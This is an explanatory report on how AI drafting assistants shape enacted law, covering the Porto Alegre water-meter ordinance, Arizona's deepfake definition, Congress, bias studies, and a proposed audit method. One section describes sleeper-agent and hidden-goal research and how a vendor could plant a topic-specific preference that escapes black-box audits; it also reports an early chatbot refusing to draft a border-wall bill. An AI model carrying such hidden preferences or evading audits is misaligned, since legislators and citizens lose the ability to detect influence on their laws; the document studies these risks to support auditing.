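# Detecting the hidden influence of AI drafting assistants on enacted law

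## How bills are written and where AI tools have entered

A drafting assistant is an AI system, general-purpose or specialised, that writes or revises the text of bills, amendments or rules. Most of the drafting assistants that legislators have publicly named are ordinary chatbots, chiefly OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both run on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous collections of text and use them to write new text. Legislators have credited chatbots with parts of their bills since early 2023, and at least two bodies, the Porto Alegre city council in Brazil and the Arizona state legislature, have enacted provisions that came from one.

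A request for a bill seldom settles everything the bill must contain. A member who wants to ban a charge may not have thought about who will enforce the ban, how large the penalty should be or whether the law should expire. A clause that the request leaves open is a discretionary provision, and a tool's default is the choice it tends to make on such a clause without instructions. Human drafters fill the same gaps, and lobbyists fill them with a client in mind. But a single AI model can fill them for hundreds of offices at once, often without anyone outside the office knowing. If its defaults lean in some direction, that bias could enter the law without any legislator having chosen it. Whether this happens, and whether anyone could detect it, are open questions.

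### From idea to statute

In the United States Congress, a bill begins with a sponsor, the member who will introduce it. The sponsor's staff may write the first draft, or an outside group may supply one. Legal experts interviewed for NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) say lobbyists frequently write proposals that lawmakers adopt with few or no changes. Such ready-made bills are called model legislation, and researchers were tracing them through state legislatures before chatbots arrived. The draft, or just a description of the policy, then usually goes to legislative counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers who turn a legislator's request into bill text. After the bill is introduced, a committee may rewrite it, and members offer amendments in committee and on the floor. If both chambers pass the same text, it goes to the president to sign. State legislatures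 follow much the same process, with the governor in the president's role.

House drafters prepare far more bills than members introduce. Burke (2025), who heads the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel, told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the Congress of 2023–24, while members introduced 10,564 bills. Amendments can greatly change a bill. One defence bill from that Congress grew from 1,008 pages when it left committee to 1,484 when it left the House, after members agreed to 338 amendments.

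Legislative counsel used to get involved earlier, at least on tax bills. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the method of Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members and staff first worked through the policy as a concept. Hussey then questioned the staff closely about their choices, the ramifications and the alternatives before he and his colleague John Buckley wrote any statutory language. In the mid-1990s the House's tax-writing committee began to require legislative text before it would consider a bill, and over time more proposals came from outside groups. The change of order matters for discretionary provisions because, under Hussey's method, a person asked about each gap before anyone filled it. When a finished text arrives first, a person or a tool has already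 filled the gaps, and a reviewer has to notice that there was a choice to make.

Chatbots can supply both ideas and wording at nearly every one of these steps. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, told McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that she had used chatbots to look at how other states protect the data they hold. The search turned up a California law, and after consulting a digital rights group about it, she introduced a bill based on it. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican in the Arizona House, gives a chatbot his first drafts and asks for counter-arguments and tighter language, according to *AI tools are being asked to draft laws* (Hersey, 2024). *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Republican congressional aide who writes appropriations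 amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. It also reports that Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, uses AI for almost everything, including legislation.

Lobbyists can use the same tools, and lawyers do not always review the text they submit. Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry a lobbyist's AI-written language could go directly to a committee chair and skip legislative counsel, though she knew of no case where it had. In the US House, Burke's office recently set up its first "formatting only" track, which lets clients who already have text ask the office to format it without any legal review. This is a sensible way to save the lawyers' time for clients who want a full review, but it means a bill can leave legislative counsel correctly formatted without a lawyer there having considered what it does.

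### The Porto Alegre ordinance

The best-documented case of machine-written law is a small measure about stolen water meters in Porto Alegre. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, had heard from constituents who objected to paying for replacements, and he also wanted to start a debate about AI. According to To Vima's *The City That’s Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, he deliberately chose a boring subject because he expected the bill to pass easily.

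The city council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, later published the prompt, the chatbot's answer and the revisions side by side on its website, which makes the case unusually easy to study. Rosário's prompt, a single sentence in Portuguese, asked for a municipal bill, originating with the council and not the executive, to stop the city's water and sewage department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. News reports give the prompt's length differently. The Associated Press story carried by The Independent gives 49 words, Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* gives 289 characters, and Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives around 250 characters. The published prompt has 49 words, or a little under 290 characters with spaces and about 240 without, so the reports probably all describe the same sentence.

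The free version of ChatGPT available at the time returned eight articles and a rationale. Rosário's office entered the text unchanged into the council's electronic system on 7 June 2023. The rationale broke off in the middle because ChatGPT had reached its length limit. The council's legislative drafting section noticed this, and on 21 June the office sent a complete rationale, also from ChatGPT. Two days later the drafting section reported that it had corrected the spelling and brought the draft into line with good legislative technique. The table compares the chatbot's articles with the law as enacted.

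| Provision | In the prompt? | ChatGPT's draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on charging for a stolen meter | Yes | Protects the property owner | Protects the user of the service |
| Who pays instead | Implied | The department replaces the meter and pays | The department bears all installation and maintenance costs |
| Duty to report the theft | No | Owner must report at once, with all necessary information | Same duty, now on the user |
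| Deadline for replacement | No | At most 30 days from the report | 30 days from the report |
| Consequence of missing it | No | Owner owes no water bills while the meter is missing | Department may not charge for unmetered periods |
| Exception for negligence | No | Department may charge an owner who failed to take adequate security measures | Department may charge only on proof of such negligence by the user |
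| Power to make further rules | No | Department may issue them | Deleted |
| Start date | No | On publication | On publication |

ChatGPT added five provisions that nobody had asked for, not counting the start date, which is standard wording. Four became law: the duty to report, the 30-day deadline, the waiver of charges and the exception for negligence. The drafting section struck out the fifth. ChatGPT arguably made its largest substantive change to something Rosário *had* asked for, since "user of the service" covers tenants as well as owners.

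Rosário knew about at least one of the additions, the waiver of bills. Global Voices reports that he told a local outlet it was a good idea and that he had kept it "even though it wasn't mine". The exception for negligence is stranger because it removes part of the protection that the bill was meant to give. A resident whose meter stood unsecured in the front yard might still have to pay. Rosário may have wanted such an exception, but nothing in his prompt suggests it.

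None of the later stages altered these provisions. In the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer Prévio nº 713/23* (2023), the council's chief lawyer addressed only points of law and left the merits to the councillors, but noted that the user normally bears the cost of a lost meter and that the council was free to shift it. The Constitution and Justice Committee also considered only the law. It approved its opinion, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Parecer CCJ*, by seven votes to none on 22 August, and Rosário, its vice-chair, was among the seven. All 36 councillors voted for the bill in October. The final text, in the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), matches the bill as filed, and the mayor signed it on 23 November as the Prefeitura Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Lei Complementar nº 993* (2023). Rosário revealed the bill's authorship six days later, according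 to Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT*. The council's president called it a dangerous precedent.

The chatbot's rationale also went into the official record, with a handful of words changed. The last paragraph of the bill as filed, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), still has a stray "a" from ChatGPT's version, although someone had changed the words right after it.

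### The Arizona definition

Kolodin's case is better known in the United States, but there is less evidence for it. His bill, HB 2394, lets candidates and ordinary citizens go to court over deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. In remarks quoted in The Hill's *Arizona lawmaker says ChatGPT helped draft new deepfakes law*, he said he struggled with the technical part and asked ChatGPT to define "deepfake". Several lawyers then reviewed the language, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024).

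The Arizona House of Representatives' official summary of *HB 2394* lists "digital impersonation" among the terms the bill defines. It records that the Senate passed the bill 29 to 0 and the House then gave it final passage 57 to 0. Governor Katie Hobbs signed it on 21 May 2024. Hersey reports that the bill's definition was the one ChatGPT had provided, a claim that rests on the word of the sponsor and of a reporter who interviewed him. The summary does not show how much of ChatGPT's wording remained after the lawyers revised it. It does not identify who wrote the definition or set the machine's text beside the revised version, as Porto Alegre's council did.

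Some lawyers think the Arizona statute is a poor one. Coble (2024), in *Arizona’s new deepfake law is well-Intentioned, but fatally flawed*, expects it to fail in a large majority of the cases it was meant for. His first complaint is that most victims will get no actual relief. That complaint concerns the remedies, whereas Kolodin credited ChatGPT only with the definition.

### Congress and Virginia

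Newer examples of enacted machine-written text are hard to find. When NPR reviewed the disclosed cases in December 2026, it named Kolodin's bill and two others, both from 2023. One was a New York Assembly member's proposal on rental agreements, and the other was a federal bill by Representative Ro Khanna, portions of which were AI-written. NPR did not describe either of these two as having become law. Politico reported in August 2026 that no bill voted on by either chamber of Congress had turned out to be entirely AI-written. This is weak reassurance, because a bill is more likely to contain some AI text than to be written entirely by AI, and one House staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to talk about it.

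The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* relays reporting by Politico's Owen Dahlkamp, who interviewed eight officials, past and present, with experience of dealing with the House's legislative counsel. Staff and outside groups were sending the office bills written with Claude and ChatGPT, and one person who has advised it said fixing them took longer than drafting from scratch. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, doubted that AI would grasp whether a pot of money ought to be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Another person gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. A default like this looks like a technicality but can change who benefits from a law, even if nobody intended it to.

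The 72% rise in requests to the office that usually accompanies this story is poor evidence about AI. It comes from Burke's 2025 testimony and compares the first 60 days of the Congress that began in 2025 (5,623 requests) with the same days in 2023 (3,271). Burke did not attribute the rise to AI. The number of bills introduced had been climbing since well before chatbots, from 6,536 in the Congress of 2015–16 to 10,564 in that of 2023–24. Members also have legal reasons to want more detailed bills, including a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that reduced agencies' power to interpret vague statutes. The surge in requests did not last, either. The Next Web reports from Burke's later testimony that the office received 23,239 requests over the first 13 months, 5.7% more than the 21,979 in the same period of the previous Congress. Excluding the first 60 days from both totals, requests fell by about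 6%.

Officials describe the burden as the time each draft takes, which a count of requests would not measure. Burke wrote in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outsiders, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review. His lawyers are less experienced than they used to be, and 58% have under ten years of service. Members and interest groups can write with any AI they like, but according to Charlotte Lee, who helped design one of the office's software tools, the office cannot use commercially available AI. A staff group in the office is evaluating Copilot.

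The practice became visible in the summer of 2026, when Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had pasted in the chatbot's answer without removing the label. "Not a shocker," Luna wrote. "Most staff use it." She said that her office had not used AI to write the amendment itself, and she told The Washington Post that there was nothing illegal about using it for the summary. She was right. House guidance even lets staff use AI to help write legislation, though not to finalise it. Most of the staff whom the Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement.

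Virginia has gone further than Congress, though with regulations rather than statutes. In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, to help cut regulation by a third. McQue reports that the software scans existing rules and guidance for things to streamline. Vulcan also offers it for drafting proposed statutes and regulations. Vulcan's chief executive has disputed McQue's reporting on two other clients, but not on Virginia. A tool used this way could bias regulations through the deletions it proposes, which leave no new wording to examine.

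### How serious is the risk?

People worry about different mechanisms of hidden influence. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) worry about manipulation. AI developers, or the legislators who use AI, could bend the law it writes to benefit one group, much as lobbyists now steer policy for their clients. Sanders and Schneier consider this a real risk, but not one dramatically different from what the public already puts up with. Hersey (2024) worries about concentration. Every lawmaker he spoke to for his article used ChatGPT, and since OpenAI's systems can already recognise political queries, the company could in principle tailor the answers.

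Priestley has the same fear about vendors, especially now that legislatures are writing the rules for AI companies. She wonders whether a chatbot will give legislators a full account of the dangers of AI if they ask for one. When she has asked, it has surprised her by supplying evidence that AI is risky. That is mildly encouraging, but a vendor could still serve its interests through a narrower definition or a lighter penalty, without its product denying that AI has risks. None of these writers cites a case of a company tampering with legislative drafts.

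In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) describes a less obvious danger: even without tampering, AI could move policy towards outcomes that look like what citizens want but are not. This might happen as a slow drift, without coordination or any goals on the AI's part. Nay thinks it would also harm AI systems' ability to learn human values, because he sees law as the best record of those values and AI influence would corrupt it.

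Nay's own experiment contains a small example of a default. He told an OpenAI model to write to the sponsor of a bill on Medicare drug prices on behalf of a drug company and seek changes that would benefit the company. The first letter mostly praised the bill. Nay then reminded the model that the company seeks profit and dislikes regulation, and told it to present its requests as serving broader goals. The second letter asked that price negotiations take research and marketing costs into account. This is only one exchange with a model long out of date, but it suggests that a default can work against the interests of the person using the tool, and that a user who notices can override it fairly easily.

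Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sees no reason for panic, though he says AI is no substitute for due diligence. He told McQue that 20-year-old interns already write a lot of legislation, and that AI might improve on some of their work. More senior staff and eventually the members vet the first drafts, so there are many chances to catch a bad clause. Calo does see a danger of conformity, because models trained on existing laws may reproduce past practice where legislators ought to depart from it. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania thinks AI might reduce human error and prejudice in lawmaking, but that legislators who rely on it might stop thinking problems through.

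Calo's case depends on what reviewers are looking for. In Porto Alegre, the drafting section checked form, and the lawyer and the committee checked legality. Each did its job, but none was responsible for asking where the 30 days had come from. The full council could have asked and did not. One dull bill, which its sponsor picked because it would pass easily, cannot show that review fails in general, and a contested bill in Congress would have opponents reading every line. But most bills are not contested like that, and the office that does the closest reading in the House is short of time. Review seems to be a real safeguard against errors and illegality, but one of unknown strength against a lawful, plausible choice that nobody requested.

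### Three separate questions

In December 2026, Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, announced a proposal for a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law if AI had replaced human decision-making in its creation. She did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that. Establishing it would require knowing at least whether someone used an AI tool to draft the text, whether the tool's defaults run consistently in some direction, and whether the law came out different from the one people would otherwise have written.

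For the Porto Alegre ordinance, the evidence on the first question is as strong as such evidence can be, because the sponsor admitted using AI and the council published the prompt and the output.

The record doesn't establish whether ChatGPT leans a particular way, because it contains only one response to a one-sentence request. To learn whether the 30-day deadline or the negligence exception is a default, someone would have to give the model the same request many times, in varied wording, and count how often each appears. Even then, the direction of any lean would be unclear in this case, because the deadline and the waiver favour residents while the exception favours the water department.

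Whether ChatGPT changed the law depends on what the ordinance is compared with. Four of its provisions came from ChatGPT, so it certainly differs from a bare version of Rosário's request. But Rosário would not have enacted that bare version. He told a newspaper that councillors commonly look up a similar law from another city and copy it, and he thought ChatGPT did much the same in its own way. Another city's law or the drafting section might have supplied the deadline or the waiver. The waiver is the provision most likely to reflect a real effect, because Rosário said the idea was not his, but he might still have found it elsewhere.

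The answers can also differ in other ways. A tool with a strong lean has no effect on the law if legislative counsel strikes out what it adds, while a tool with no lean can change a law through a single arbitrary choice that nobody revisits, as may have happened with the 30 days. Priestley's data bill is a harder case. A chatbot helped lead her to the California law, so it may well have affected what she introduced, but an investigator who searched her bill for machine-written sentences might find only wording from the California law.

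## Testing a drafting tool for policy leanings

Repeating the Porto Alegre request would show whether the 30-day deadline was a default, but not where the default came from or whether ChatGPT leans a particular way on rent, policing or data privacy. Researchers have often tested chatbots for political leanings using questionnaires, essays and policy advice, but apparently never using bills. Those tests found real leanings, though not always the same ones, and their flaws suggest how to design a better test for bill drafting.

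### Where a leaning can come from

If a model's training text contains more writing from one political side, the model may reproduce that side's views more often. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured this imbalance for three models whose training data is public. They analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets, using two other language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. The great majority were neutral. In the largest dataset, 3.8% leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Across all six, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The true gap may be wider, because when tested on news articles labelled by people, the sorting method identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

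Ceron and colleagues also compared the training data with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The two correlated at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is consistent with models absorbing political views from their training text, but eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that the text caused the stances.

Companies then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its answers by people or other AI systems. This stage turns a model that only predicts text, called a base model, into a chatbot, and it can add its own political leaning. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, found that chatbots leaned further left than base models. This need not be deliberate. Rozado suggests that raters may follow the cultural norms around them or guess what their employers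 want. But base models often write incoherent answers, which makes their politics hard to measure, so part of the difference may not be real.

Vendors and customers can also give a model standing instructions, which it receives before each request and which the user may never see. A vendor of legislative software might tell its tool to put a state agency in charge of enforcement unless the user asks for something else. A party caucus might add its platform. How much such instructions would shift a draft probably depends on the model. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) asked 27 models for essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, and told them to write from various extreme political positions. Depending on the model, the views expressed covered from about 1% to 67% of the quiz's political map.

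Some developers deliberately build political models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* covers seven chatbots, two of them overtly political. Rozado's comparison included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, that had received extra training on politically skewed text. Both mostly wrote the policy recommendations their names suggest. The same training would work on a model whose name didn't disclose its slant.

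### Preferences that appear only on some subjects

A vendor could quietly influence the law by biasing a model on one subject, without moving it left or right overall. An AI company, for example, might care only about bills on AI liability, and its model could behave neutrally on all other subjects. Suppose that a planted preference affects one bill subject in 500. An auditor who tests 50 subjects at random has about a 10% chance of including that one. If the auditor does include it, an overall score would average it with 49 ordinary subjects, and the effect would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. The trigger could also be the name of a state or a phrase that only one committee uses.

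Researchers have built models like this on purpose. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all succeeded. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

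That was one exercise with one model, but a legislature that subscribes to a commercial chatbot is in much the same position as the fourth team. It can improve its odds of finding a planted leaning by concentrating on subjects where the vendor has something to gain, such as AI liability, copyright and data centres. Even then, finding nothing would be only weak evidence that nobody had planted anything. Ordinary leanings are much easier to find because they affect many subjects and nobody is trying to hide them.

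### Essays and policy advice

Rozado's test of policy advice comes closest to the work of a legislative office. Each of 20 chatbots gave 30 recommendations on each of 27 policy topics. The prompts were neutral, for example asking how the United States could refine its policies on the topic. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then labelled each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. All 20 chatbots produced mostly left-leaning recommendations.

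This result depends on what one model classifies as left-leaning, so Rozado also compared the chatbots' wording with speeches in Congress, using 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats favour and 1,000 that Republicans favour. Every chatbot's wording was closer to the Democrats'. The method seems sound for news articles, where its scores correlated at 0.80 with outside ratings of the outlets' bias. But it may exaggerate a chatbot's lean, because Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English.

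The Manhattan Institute, which published Rozado's report, is a conservative think tank. However, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in what models wrote about contentious topics.

In a larger test, *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 3,916 templates for writing tasks (such as "write a blog about") from real chatbot conversations and combined them with 212 political issues. Each issue came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 2.49 million prompts. Each of eight models answered a subset of 636,000 prompts five times. A model was counted as having a clear default on an issue if at least half its answers took the same stance. The models had clear defaults on 74% to 85% of the issues, and these defaults were often neutral.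 GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a clear default on 180 issues and was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of them.

Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters on 20 of the issues, using answers that visitors to a political website had volunteered. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. They also resembled each other very closely, so an office could not remove a leaning just by switching vendors, at least among the models tested in November 2024.

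Two issues, both about Chinese politics, were exceptions. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often gave neutral answers about internet restrictions in China, where the other models leaned negative, and it mostly wrote positively about China's political system. Röttger and colleagues suggest that where a model was developed may have shaped these answers, but nothing in their data shows that anyone planted the difference. A general score would miss it, because Qwen looked almost identical to the other models when averaged over all 212 issues.

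Users can override most defaults, though stronger defaults were harder to override. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote a positive text on 79% of issues when asked for one, and a negative text on 93%. It also tended to hedge. On 77 issues, when asked for a positive text, it usually wrote one that was positive but included unrequested drawbacks. The negligence exception in the Porto Alegre bill may be a similar hedge, but unlike a caveat in an essay, it has legal force and can make a resident pay for a new water meter.

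More recent models look less uniform. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six current models Swedish-language prompts based on 107 policy propositions and 77 of the IssueBench templates, and collected 148,302 responses. OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 and took a more conservative line than the others on migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but their distances to the various parties were similar, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Another AI model labelled the responses, and people have not yet finished checking those labels.

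The Swedish results suggest that a test of bill drafting may mistake compliance with the prompt for a policy leaning. When the prompt was supposedly neutral, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 propositions. The five models other than Grok leaned on average towards introducing a third legal gender, and about as strongly towards repealing the law that makes it easier to change legal gender. This odd combination makes more sense if the models were partly just complying with the request. One of the "neutral" prompts asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which assumes a position in favour.

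A request for a bill is even less neutral, because it specifies what the law should do. Bruinsma and colleagues found that when the models were explicitly asked to argue for or against a proposition, they did so 83% to 99% of the time, so a legislator who asks for a ban will almost certainly get one. Any leaning would have to be in the parts of the bill the legislator did not think about.

### Comments on federal rules

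Tests on regulations come closer to those details, and their results differ. A US federal agency must invite public comments on a proposed rule before making it final. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million such comments and built a test, DOCKETBench, from 558 proposed rules. They asked five models to comment on each rule, split the comments into separate claims, and had GPT-4o-mini compare these with similar claims from real commenters. A model's agreement with a group of commenters is the share of claim pairs that made the same point, counting only pairs that made either the same point or opposing ones. The table shows each model's highest and lowest agreement when it was not told to speak for anyone in particular.

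| Model | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Government bodies, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | Government bodies, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

Only 21% to 33% of the models' claims matched or opposed a real comment. Most of the rest were on a topic that people had raised but made a point that nobody had made. So a figure of 68% does not mean that government commenters had made 68% of the model's claims.

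The union figures are also weaker evidence of bias than they look. They rest on only 170 to 374 pairs for each model, and other commenters disagree with unions a lot too. Spangher and colleagues write in their main text that models side against unions more than people do, but they conclude in an appendix that the models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. They did not run the comparison that would show which is right. About half the gap between how often models agree with unions and how often they agree with everyone else comes from subject matter, since three quarters of the unions' claims concern safety, where models agree less with all groups. The direction of the result does seem reliable, because two other AI judges also put unions last.

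GPT-5-mini and people differed most clearly in the kind of argument they made. GPT-5-mini asked the agency to modify the rule in 86% of its claims and opposed the rule in 5%, compared with 44% and 30% for people. Procedural arguments, such as complaints that a provision was unclear, made up 60% of its arguments and 16% of people's. It almost never appealed to personal experience. Telling a model to write as a union changed which side it took but had little effect on what it argued about.

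A model can lean left on questionnaires and still take positions close to those of government and industry on proposed rules. GPT-4o-mini was in both sets of tests. In IssueBench, cutting carbon emissions was one of the issues on which its essays were most one-sidedly positive. In DOCKETBench, pooling the five models, agreement with commenters was lowest on environmental arguments, at 43%. An essay on carbon emissions is about whether cutting them is good, while an agency proposing an emissions rule already assumes it is and asks about limits, deadlines and reporting. An environmental group might demand a stricter limit, but a model that favours lower emissions in general might still ask for clearer definitions and a phased start, much as an industry lawyer would. The tests also differ in whom they compare models with, since IssueBench used Democratic and Republican voters and DOCKETBench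 used whoever had commented on the rule.

Neither test measures how a model drafts statutes. An essay prompt lets the model pick a side, and a proposed rule gives it someone else's text to criticise. In a drafting request, the sponsor has already chosen the policy, and the model has to write the provisions that carry it out. A model that writes sympathetically about tenants might still draft a tenants' rights bill with no penalty for landlords who break it. Another might add penalties to every bill, regardless of which party would favour them.

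### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which models draft statutes from fixed instructions and researchers then code the clauses for policy leanings. The closest attempts measured something else. The Washington Times (2023), for example, asked ChatGPT for several bills soon after the chatbot's release. ChatGPT produced bills to ban assault weapons, defund the immigration enforcement agency and legalise marijuana, but refused to write one to fund a border wall. This shows which bills an early chatbot would write, but not what it put in them. Refusals are also not a hidden influence, because the user sees them at once.

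George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes a trial in which ChatGPT and Grok analysed a major defence procurement bill and suggested improvements. The researchers wanted to know if the models were useful, and found the results promising.

In the most systematic attempt, *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the changes in 15 real Romanian law proposals and asked them to write the official rationale that accompanies each one. Another model scored the results against the real rationales. The three best models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for overall closeness, but all six did worse on unusual local proposals, where they invented plausible reasons. Lucau and Voicu conclude that a model's ignorance of local context is a bigger danger to legislators than a consistent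 ideological lean.

They may be right about the models' ignorance, which would also affect discretionary provisions. A model that knows little about Romanian courts could easily choose the wrong one to enforce a law. But their scores measured closeness to the official rationale, not political direction, so the scores are poor evidence that the lean is small. A rationale also comes after the policy choices, so somebody had already decided who would enforce the proposals, and how, before the models saw them.

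### How to audit a drafting assistant

An auditor could run the missing experiment with existing methods. The auditor would begin with a set of drafting instructions, ideally real requests from legislative offices, because realistic prompts are the main strength of IssueBench. Offices rarely publish these requests, so the auditor would probably need a legislature's help. Some instructions should be as short as Rosário's single sentence and others detailed, since a detailed request leaves fewer decisions to the tool.

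The set should also include bills that appeal to opposite political sides. A private right to sue lets individuals take violators to court themselves. If a tool adds this right to a consumer privacy bill, that looks like a left-leaning default. But if the tool also adds it to a bill that lets parents challenge school library books, the default is better described as a general tendency to provide for private lawsuits.

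Before generating any drafts, the auditor would list the discretionary provisions for each instruction and decide how to code them. Making the list afterwards would make it too easy to pick the clauses that happened to look biased. The table gives an invented example for an instruction to make data brokers (companies that sell personal information) delete a person's data when asked.

| Discretionary provision | What the coders record | Whom it tends to help |
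|---|---|---|
| Private right to sue | Present or absent | Residents, and lawyers who bring such cases |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, agency, local prosecutor or nobody | Depends on the enforcer's budget and politics |
| Maximum penalty | Amount per violation | Residents, if it is high |
| Time to fix a violation before any penalty | Number of days, or none | Companies |
| Exemption for small firms | Size limit, or none | Small data brokers |
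| Effect on local laws | Overrides them, preserves them or silent | Companies, if it overrides stricter local laws |
| Expiry date | Number of years, or none | Opponents of the law |

Each tool then has to draft each bill many times, because its output can vary even with the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) cites a study in which some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal questions at that setting. The auditor should test the product that offices use, with its standing instructions in place, and record the version and date, because vendors change their models without much notice.

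The auditor should vary the wording of the instruction to separate a stable default from a reaction to one phrase. Ceron and colleagues set a high standard, with 72 versions of every statement and 30 answers to each. The auditor should also vary the information the tool has about the user. The same request could come from a Democrat's office, a Republican's office or an office with no stated party, with everything else held constant. A tool that gave Democrats a private right to sue and gave Republicans time to fix violations might look balanced on average while steering each office towards its presumed preference.

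With 10 instructions, 5 wordings of each, 3 versions of the user's party and 10 repeats, the audit would have 1,500 drafts for each tool. Coding the drafts would take more work than generating them, because coding seven provisions in each would require 10,500 judgements, and at least some of those need a second coder. The coders should not know which drafts came from a machine, so the auditor would mix in human-written bills and put everything in the same format. Coders may still sometimes guess correctly.

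Clauses should be easier to label consistently than political stances because they are more concrete. When two people labelled 200 training documents for Ceron and colleagues, their agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on financial policy. It is easier to judge whether a bill lets people sue than whether a document favours a restrictive financial policy.

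Language models could do some of the coding, but only after being checked against human coders. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested commercial research tools on questions about states' unemployment insurance laws. Westlaw AI scored 64% and Lexis+ AI 41% on a measure that penalises both missed provisions and false ones. Those tools had to find the relevant law as well as read it, so coding a single draft should be easier. But the systems in that test also confused related legal concepts and misread exceptions, and an audit of discretionary provisions would involve many closely related concepts and exceptions.

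### A worked example

Suppose an auditor asks one tool for 50 drafts of the data broker bill and compares them with 200 human-written statutes on the same subject. In this invented example, a private right to sue appears in 36 of the 50 drafts (72%) and 60 of the 200 statutes (30%).

The gap is 42 percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, the auditor calculates its standard error:

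√(0.72 × 0.28 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.071

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 14 points, on either side of the gap, so it runs from 28 to 56 points. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large, so the tool includes a private right to sue more often than the people who wrote these statutes, at least for this instruction.

This result provides little evidence about other bills, because all 50 drafts answer requests for the same one. More drafts would narrow the interval without showing what the tool does with a bill on rent. The clause also isn't necessarily a bad idea, and the sponsor might accept it. If the auditor tested 20 provisions this way, about one would probably fall outside its 95% interval even if the tool had no leanings, so a single striking clause from a long list deserves some suspicion. The Swedish study's correction for multiple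 comparisons addresses this problem.

The interval also assumes that the 200 statutes are independent, and they probably are not. In a study of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, the ACLU (2026) notes that proposals often borrow language from one another. If the 200 statutes were really 40 texts, each enacted by five states, the auditor would have only 40 independent human choices, and the interval would widen to about 23 to 61 points. That interval still excludes zero, but with a smaller gap it might not.

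The choice of human baseline matters even more than the statistics. Enacted statutes, unlike the tool's drafts, have been through bargaining, and companies often fight private rights to sue. Bills as introduced might be a fairer comparison. If 120 of 200 introduced bills had the clause (60%), the tool's apparent leaning would mostly reflect what legislatures remove. The gap would shrink to 12 points, with an interval from about −2 to 26, and the auditor could no longer rule out chance.

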